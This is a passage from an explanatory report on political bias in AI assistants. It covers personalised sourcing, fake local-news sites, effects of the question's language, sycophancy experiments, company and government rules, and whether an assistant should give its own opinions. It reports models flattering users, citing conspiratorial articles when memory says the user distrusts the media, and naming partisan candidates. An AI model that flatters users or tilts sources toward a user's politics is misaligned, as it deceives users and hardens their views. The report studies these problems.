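| User is a Republican | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| User is a Democrat | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| User distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |

The first and last shifts were statistically significant, but the Democratic one was not. The Republican shift is like replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. Among individual models, only GPT-6.1 Sol (+0.24) and GPT-6 Astra (+0.13) showed a significant Republican shift, and none of the three Claude models did. GPT-6.1 Sol would still have leaned left after its shift, at about −0.12, so its Republican users got a more even set of sources than users it had no information about. A stored memory that the user was a professor or an estate agent had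 no significant effect.

More worryingly, the memory about distrust raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article from 24% without memory to 54%. The three OpenAI models never cited one. A model can cite a false story to correct it, but the citation still leads readers to that story.

Hagar found a change in sources, but the Princeton researchers found no substantial one. A likely reason for the difference is that Hagar stated the user's party plainly right before the question, while the memory in a real account may contain nothing so explicit.

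Publishers can also disguise their politics. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which describes itself as a local news outlet, though all 16 of its stories were about McCann. It is one of ten such sites that each promote one Democrat in a close House race, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. In NPR's test, 19 responses, about half, cited at least one article from these sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting them, so the problem isn't inevitable.

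A judge that reads only the text of an answer would miss this, because the *Beacon* looks like any small newspaper. An assistant could catch some of these sites by checking whether they have ever written about another candidate.

Search engines have similar weaknesses. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they failed more often than chatbots, and both cited state-controlled or state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. But chatbot users often read a site's claims before seeing its name, and may never look at the link, whereas search engines show the name first.

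### The language of the question

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that writes neutrally in one language also does so in another. Eleven models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. The researchers asked each model for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones on every topic in every language, which gave them about 74,000 passages.

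They trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, then used it to place the neutral passages between the two. They call the average position of these neutral passages the neutral point. A neutral Greek text about immigration, for example, might read more like the same model's Greek case for immigration than its case against. This method avoids deciding what counts as left-wing in each country, but the results therefore don't show whether a language makes models more left-wing.

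Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral point as the choice of model did. That sounds dramatic, but systematic variation was only 12% of the total:

| Source of variation | Approximate share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language | 88% |
| Language | 7% |
| Topic | 3% |
| Model | 1% |

The prompts in the first row differed in more than wording, because they also asked for different genres and aspects of a topic. Still, a single prompt is very weak evidence of a model's usual position, and changing the language has a larger effect than changing the model.

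No language favoured the same side on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language. The pattern was similar across models, which could mean that they learned it from similar texts or that the translations caused it. The researchers translated each phrase only once, and if a phrase sounds slightly more approving in Korean than in English, every model might respond to that. The classifier agreed only weakly with human raters on single passages, but considerably better on the average for a topic.

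The same researchers used an AI judge to compare the passages for and against each position, much as Anthropic does with paired prompts. The judge rated 14.5% of all pairs as uneven, but between 25% and 40% of those on gender, immigration and climate change. Results can therefore be poor on the subjects people argue about most even when the overall score is good.

### What agreement does to certainty

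Personalised slant mostly gives people more of what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows why this could mislead even a careful reader, and a small calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a $15 minimum wage would cost many jobs, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that a study is twice as likely to find large losses if this is true as if it is false. After reading three independent studies that found large losses, the person should multiply the odds by two three times:

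1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, or a probability of 12 ÷ 13 ≈ 92%

That is sound reasoning if the three studies are a fair sample. But if the assistant picked them because they fit the user's guess, the user has become much more certain without learning anything about whether the guess is right.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also reports an experiment, unrelated to politics, in which people tried to work out a hidden rule behind number sequences. Ordinary chatbots behaved no differently from chatbots instructed to supply confirming examples. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which was also not about politics, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

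*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four models and four political topics. After short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect on both. Real assistants usually fall between these two, so their effects are probably smaller.

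The experiments also separated two parts of sycophancy. A one-sided choice of facts made people more extreme and more certain, while being told they were right made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer could therefore keep an assistant's friendly tone and correct its choice of facts.

Users may not ask for that correction. They preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the ones that challenged them as highly biased. This resembles the hostile media effect.

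### How much do these shifts matter?

For a single answer, the average effect of memory is probably tiny. The 0.10 SD in the Princeton audit describes how much the slant of answers changed, which is different from a change in people's opinions. The experiment by Velez and colleagues on social media allows a rough conversion. People who got a favourable account instead of a balanced one ended up 0.168 SD more positive. If that difference is worth 3 points on the Princeton scale, and opinions move in proportion, a shift of 0.08 points would change opinions by

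0.168 × 0.08 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.004 SD

That is about a tenth of a point on a 0–100 scale. Both assumptions could be wrong, but the true figure would have to be many times larger to matter to any one reader. Repetition might increase the effect, although the brief remarks in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment had almost none.

The average doesn't show unusual cases, such as the Michigan voter whose answer moved by the full 3 points. It also doesn't show direction, which matters because an assistant that leans towards each user's party pushes people in opposite directions. These pushes might cancel out in the vote but still leave the two parties' supporters slightly further apart. They would also cancel out in a test that averaged the slant over all users, so a developer has to compare answers for users on each side.

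### The case for and against personal answers

Some personalisation just makes an answer more useful. A rise to $15 would more than double the minimum wage in a state that uses the federal $7.25, but add only a dollar in a state that already requires $14. An assistant that knows where a user lives can say which applies. It can also focus on what the user cares about, so that someone who has said the cost of living matters most to her doesn't get an answer that is half about foreign policy. Sam Altman made a broader argument in 2023, according to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*. He said OpenAI would try to make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible, but that the solution was personalisation, because "neutral" means different things to different people.

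Altman's argument is weaker when the assistant guesses what a user values. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. A model that infers a Republican's view of the minimum wage from his party will often be wrong, and he may never learn that the model guessed his view.

Private answers are also less exposed to public criticism, because only the person who asked ChatGPT sees what it wrote. When a newspaper publishes a slanted article, all its readers see the same text and any of them can object. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* raises a related concern that social media may have led more people to seek news that confirms their views, which weakened the competition between outlets to establish neutral facts. Answers written for one person could weaken that competition further.

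Sarah Cen, who led the MIT study, told Kulp that it could be better to start with "a fairly generic answer" and let the conversation shape what follows. This gives users more control, because they see the general version first and choose what to pursue. But it takes longer, and many people will stop after the first reply.

An assistant can reasonably tailor facts to someone's situation while keeping the main arguments the same for everyone. For example, it can tell a café owner how a $15 minimum wage would affect her wage bill and also explain why her staff might want it. A developer can test this by changing only the party in the assistant's memory of her, from Republican to Democrat, while keeping the café and state the same. If the arguments, their order or their length consistently change, the assistant is adapting to her politics.

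## Should an assistant give its own view, decline, or set out the sides?

Even if an assistant gives the café owner and her staff the same arguments about the minimum wage, any of them may still ask what it thinks. It could give an opinion, decline, or set out the two sides again. The big AI companies have published relevant rules or statements, and most prefer setting out the sides unless the user asks for something else. They differ more about refusals and about what to do when a user insists.

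### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values on October 29, 2026, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, if ChatGPT's memory suggests that a user votes Republican, ChatGPT should not lean that way unasked, but it should write the Republican case if the user requests it.

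The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more revealing examples than the current one. Under it, a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal gives the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it clearly condemns slavery. Asked "Do you believe in affirmative action?", it may reply that it has no opinions, or call the topic complex and summarise both sides. If a user insists that it pick a side, it can flip an imaginary coin. It should not avoid a subject just because people disagree about it, because refusing "is itself a form of agenda" and favours the status quo. These examples are probably still a fair guide, because the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

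One of the 2025 rules was that the model should give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", which is hard to reconcile with a balanced answer. A factual claim with more evidence deserves more weight, but popularity is a poor reason to give a moral view more space. If 70% of a country supports the death penalty, a literal reading of the rule would leave the case against it less than a third of the answer.

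Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which it calls the final authority on its vision for the model. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the habits of professionals who serve the public and, by default, to keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself. Claude can decline to give a view while acknowledging that it has one, whereas the assistant in OpenAI's example reply denied having any. Anthropic also asks Claude to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognise, and warns against false balance.

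Google, Meta and xAI have published less on the subject. Under Google's guidelines, its Gemini app should give several points of view on disputed political topics unless the user wants a specific one. In 2024, however, Google made Gemini refuse many questions about elections and send people to its search engine. Meta treats refusals as a fault. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue and reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%.

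In 2025 xAI (now SpaceXAI) began publishing the hidden instructions it gives Grok. One version for Grok 4 let the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and look for a nonpartisan one. Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, an explicit request for one perspective overrides the default.

A company's rules state its aims, but its models may fall short of them. In the audit *SpecEval* (2025), for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied less with the company's rules on avoiding political manipulation than with its rules on average. The public also had little part in writing these rules. OpenAI compared people's preferences with rankings that a model produced from the Model Spec and found about 80% agreement, but the disagreements clustered in certain areas, including political content. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five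 core values* that the company is now asking people where they disagree with the new version.

### What the US government asks for

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, covers the language models that federal agencies buy, not those sold to the public. Under the order, these models should answer truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

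The last condition makes the order partly a disclosure rule. OpenAI's 2025 rules let an outside developer build a chatbot that always opposes affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know about the slant. Under the order, a federal agency using such a chatbot would have to be told. A larger gap is that the order covers only slant introduced "intentionally", so it misses any that training can produce without anyone intending it.

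Guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 requires agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for basic items, such as a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for bias test results, but the guidance sets no minimum score. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and none from the right, so it would probably do badly in a test of equal approval.

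Companies that want federal contracts may find it simplest to train one model that satisfies the order and sell it to everyone. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity about even-handedness to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The campaign can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic began reporting on political bias months before the order.

### What teachers have learned about giving their opinions

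In a 1986 article, the education researcher Thomas Kelly described four stances a teacher can take on a controversial issue. Each has an equivalent for an AI assistant.

| Kelly's stance | What the teacher does | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive neutrality | Keeps the issue out of the classroom | Decline |
| Exclusive partiality | Teaches one position as the correct one | Argue one side |
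| Neutral impartiality | Leads a fair discussion without giving a view | Give a balanced answer |
| Committed impartiality | Leads a fair discussion and also gives a view | Give a balanced answer, then an opinion |

Kelly preferred committed impartiality, in which a teacher gives an opinion and welcomes criticism of it, arguing that this shows students how to hold a political view while keeping an open mind.

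Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied 35 teachers and about 1,000 students in the American Midwest for *The Political Classroom* (2015). They found good reasons both for and against teachers sharing their political views, and left each teacher to decide based on the particular class. Disclosure can make a teacher more honest and easier to challenge, because students don't have to guess the teacher's bias. But teachers give out grades, so students may copy the teacher's opinion or keep quiet about their own. A discussion of the minimum wage can also turn into a discussion of what the teacher thinks.

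Hess and McAvoy were more critical of what they called political seepage, such as when a teacher who claims to be neutral makes sarcastic remarks about a politician. Students pick up the teacher's view without hearing an argument they could answer. An assistant does something similar when it calls one side's plan "sensible" in passing or rebuts only one side's arguments.

Disclosing a view is in one respect safer for an assistant than for a teacher, because an assistant doesn't grade anyone and a user can disagree with it in private. But it is also less informative. A teacher who says "I'd vote for $15" will probably hold the same view next week, and students can judge it against what they have learned about the teacher over months. Alali and colleagues found that a model's stated view often depends on the wording of the question, so one stated opinion could give the user false confidence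 about where the model leans.

### When one speaker has hundreds of millions of listeners

Teachers' opinions partly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 teachers each tell their classes what they think about a $15 minimum wage, and each is equally likely to be for or against it. The number of supporters will typically differ from the number of opponents by about √10,000 = 100 teachers, or 1% of the total. If one assistant gives all those classes the same opinion, the imbalance is 100%. Real teachers share backgrounds and don't form their views independently, so their opinions cancel out less, but students still hear from several teachers over the years.

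An assistant's opinion could have a small effect on a vote and still matter. If two million people in a state vote on the $15 wage, a tenth of them ask the same assistant about it, and its opinion makes one in 100 of those switch from no to yes, then 2,000 people switch. That changes the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only a very close contest. But its opinion would shift votes in the same direction in every state that held such a vote.

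A company can also change its assistant's opinion overnight for every user, while no education minister can do that with teachers' opinions. This is a reason to be more cautious about an assistant's opinions than about a teacher's, even if each user finds the opinion harmless.

### The case for each policy

Declining keeps an assistant from pushing anyone towards a position on an issue such as the minimum wage, and it spares companies embarrassing screenshots. The harm from declining falls mostly on people who have no well-informed friend to ask and no time to read ten articles. Someone also has to decide which subjects are too political to discuss, and that list can be slanted. Defenders of declining can reply that the assistant need only withhold its verdict and can still explain the issue. That rule is sensible, but it makes declining almost the same as giving a balanced answer.

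Openly giving a view is honest. If users know that a model leans towards $15, they can allow for the lean, as they would with a newspaper's editorial. But a frank opinion from a source that people trust may work as a recommendation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fullest notice did make people more resistant, but it disclosed secret orders to persuade them, which is much more alarming than "I'd vote yes". The best reply is Kelly's proposal that the assistant give both cases first, then its opinion and reasons, so that users have the means to reject it. The experiments on slanted chatbots don't show how much one sentence of opinion adds to an otherwise balanced answer, so this version of the policy could be less risky than it looks.

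A balanced answer is useful to people on both sides and doesn't require the model to have a stable view. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which positions count as sides, which arguments represent them and which facts come first, and these choices aren't obvious in the answer. Stray argues that objectivity, in the sense of balance or fairness, is too incoherent to be a useful standard. Defenders of balance can reply that people on each side can inspect these choices. For example, opponents of a $15 minimum wage can point out that an answer left out small towns, and the developer can add them. An assistant can also tell users about important choices, such as covering only the federal minimum and not regional rates.

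The fourth policy is to let openly partisan assistants compete, rather than have one assistant for everybody. Readers in many countries choose between left-wing and right-wing newspapers, and few people think the government should make them all neutral. Competition would limit any one company's influence, and each company would have an incentive to find errors in its rivals' assistants. Partisan assistants would also suit people who find a neutral tone evasive, or who want advice that starts from their religion or their trade union's principles.

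The usual objection is that people would hear only their own side. Stray and colleagues found that readers approve more of answers that agree with them, so companies would have a commercial reason to provide such answers. Supporters can reply that many people already get their news this way, and that a labelled conservative assistant is more honest than a supposedly neutral one with a hidden lean. This is a reasonable point, but people use an assistant for much more than news. Someone may pick one because it writes good code, or because an employer pays for it, and get its politics too.

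A partisan assistant's label may also be wrong. In the Washington Post's test, even Gab's model Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. A partisan assistant has to be tested as carefully as a neutral one, if only to check that customers get the slant they chose.

### Is neutrality impossible?

All the rules that ask for neutrality face an objection that Fisher and colleagues set out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). They define political neutrality as the absence of bias, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

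1. Whether an answer is neutral depends on what it is compared with, and people disagree about the right comparison. An answer that treats the $7.25 minimum as the normal state of affairs makes $15 look like a radical change. One that starts from what a family needs to live on makes $7.25 look like the oddity.
2. A model learns from text that people with political views wrote, and no collection of text represents all views equally.
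3. Developers add their own judgements when they choose how to train the model and which answers to reward.
4. Users add more, because the way they ask affects the answer and their own politics affect how they read it.
5. A perfectly neutral model would therefore be out of reach. It would not always be desirable either, since few people want neutrality about slavery.

Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Four apply to single answers, three to a whole system and one to the market.

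| Approximation | Example for the minimum wage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss wage policy" | Withholds help |
| Avoidance | Gives the current rate and none of the arguments | Leaves out what people disagree about |
| Reasonable pluralism | Gives the main reasonable positions | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Argues for $15 and says that the answer leans left | The user still has to find the other case |
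| Uniform neutrality | Treats requests from supporters and opponents alike | Can be equally unhelpful to both |
| Reflective neutrality | Follows each user's own politics | Strengthens what people already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slant | Few users will read it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among assistants with different slants | May divide the public |

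The first premise is the strongest because data can't show whether $7.25 or a family's budget is the right starting point, while better data could reduce the problems in the second and third. An assistant can still mention both starting points, and people on both sides may then accept the answer as fair. Maximum equal approval relies on that acceptance and doesn't require an answer free of all assumptions.

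The conclusion is also less dramatic than the title. People can have good reasons to prefer one imperfect approximation of neutrality to another, just as they prefer some maps to others though no map is perfectly accurate. But by this argument, no company can correctly claim that its model has no bias. The approximations conflict with each other. An assistant can't refuse to discuss the minimum wage and also explain the main positions on it, or treat all users alike while following each one's politics. A developer who promises "neutrality" should therefore say which approximation it means.

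### Three requests

The policies look different when a user wants something specific.

| Policy | "Who should I vote for?" | "Write me an essay against gun control" | "What do you really think about abortion?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Gives no help with the choice | Writes nothing | Changes the subject |
| State a view | Names a candidate | Writes the essay and adds whether it agrees | Gives an opinion with reasons |
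| Set out the sides | Compares the candidates | Writes about both sides, which the user didn't ask for | Explains both positions |
| Openly partisan assistant | Names its own side's candidate | Depends on which side it supports | Gives its side's position |

**"Who should I vote for?"** A test before the 2026 midterms shows what can happen when a model names a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes how the research studio Convovo asked two models about nearly 500 races and told them to name one person without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. They agreed on less than 10% of the races. Two models that picked parties at those rates and ignored the candidates would agree about as often:

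(0.92 × 0.03) + (0.08 × 0.97) ≈ 0.11

The test therefore gives no evidence that the merits of individual candidates led the models to agree. The recommendation a voter got would have depended largely on which app they used.

OpenAI replied that the researchers used a developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit gives this some support, because ChatGPT almost never gave users an outright recommendation. But those users had not told ChatGPT to avoid hedging, so the two tests measured different things.

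When a voter asks whom to vote for, the assistant can ask which issues matter most to her, compare the candidates' records on them, and point out where they have little record. This is better than naming a candidate or refusing to answer. If she says that a $15 minimum wage matters most to her and only one candidate supports it, the assistant should tell her which one, because she has chosen the priority and the candidates' positions are facts. It shouldn't choose her priorities for her, even if she demands a name.

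When a user asks for an essay against gun control, a one-sided answer deceives nobody, because the user asked for one side. OpenAI's 2025 rules treated refusing this kind of request as a violation, and gave the example of an essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys. In its constitution, Anthropic likewise asks Claude to make a case well whether or not Claude agrees with it. A good essay against gun control might argue that people in remote areas can't rely on the police to arrive in time, and that new rules mostly burden owners who already obey the law. The assistant shouldn't invent statistics to support either point.

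After writing an essay against gun control, the assistant could add a line offering the opposing arguments, which would help a student prepare for a debate. It should then do the same after an essay in favour of gun control. A stronger worry is that people could use the assistant to mass-produce political messages. For example, a lobby group could ask for 500 letters to a senator from 500 invented voters. The assistant can refuse to write the letters, because they would deceive the senator about who holds the opinion, and still write the essay.

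A user who asks an assistant "What do you really think about abortion?" seems to suspect that it is hiding something, and it might be. The reply "I don't have any opinions" is simple, but it misleads if the model takes the same side whenever someone forces it to choose. "I have a view but I'd rather not share it" is more candid in that case, but it encourages users to guess, and people with strong feelings may guess that the view is hostile to theirs. "It's a complex topic" avoids both problems but tells the user almost nothing.

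A fourth reply explains why the assistant is holding back and then gives the user something to think about:

> I won't give you a verdict. Any verdict I gave might change with how you asked, and it would come from my training rather than from lived experience. People who oppose abortion believe that a fetus is already a human being with a right to life, so that even a very hard pregnancy doesn't justify ending that life. People who support abortion rights believe that nobody should have to continue a pregnancy against her will, and many of them think an early fetus is not yet a person with rights. Many others accept parts of both arguments and would allow abortion up to a certain stage.

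A user who wanted a straight answer may still find this evasive. Kelly would probably have had some sympathy, since a teacher who always avoids taking a side never shows students what it is like to commit to one. But an assistant has no such commitment to show, and its opinion would reach far more people than a teacher's. Researchers could test whether the explanation helps by giving people on both sides of the issue the same two paragraphs of arguments after different openings: a denial, a polite refusal, this explanation or an opinion. They could compare how much people trust the assistant, whether their views change, and whether they can explain the position they reject.
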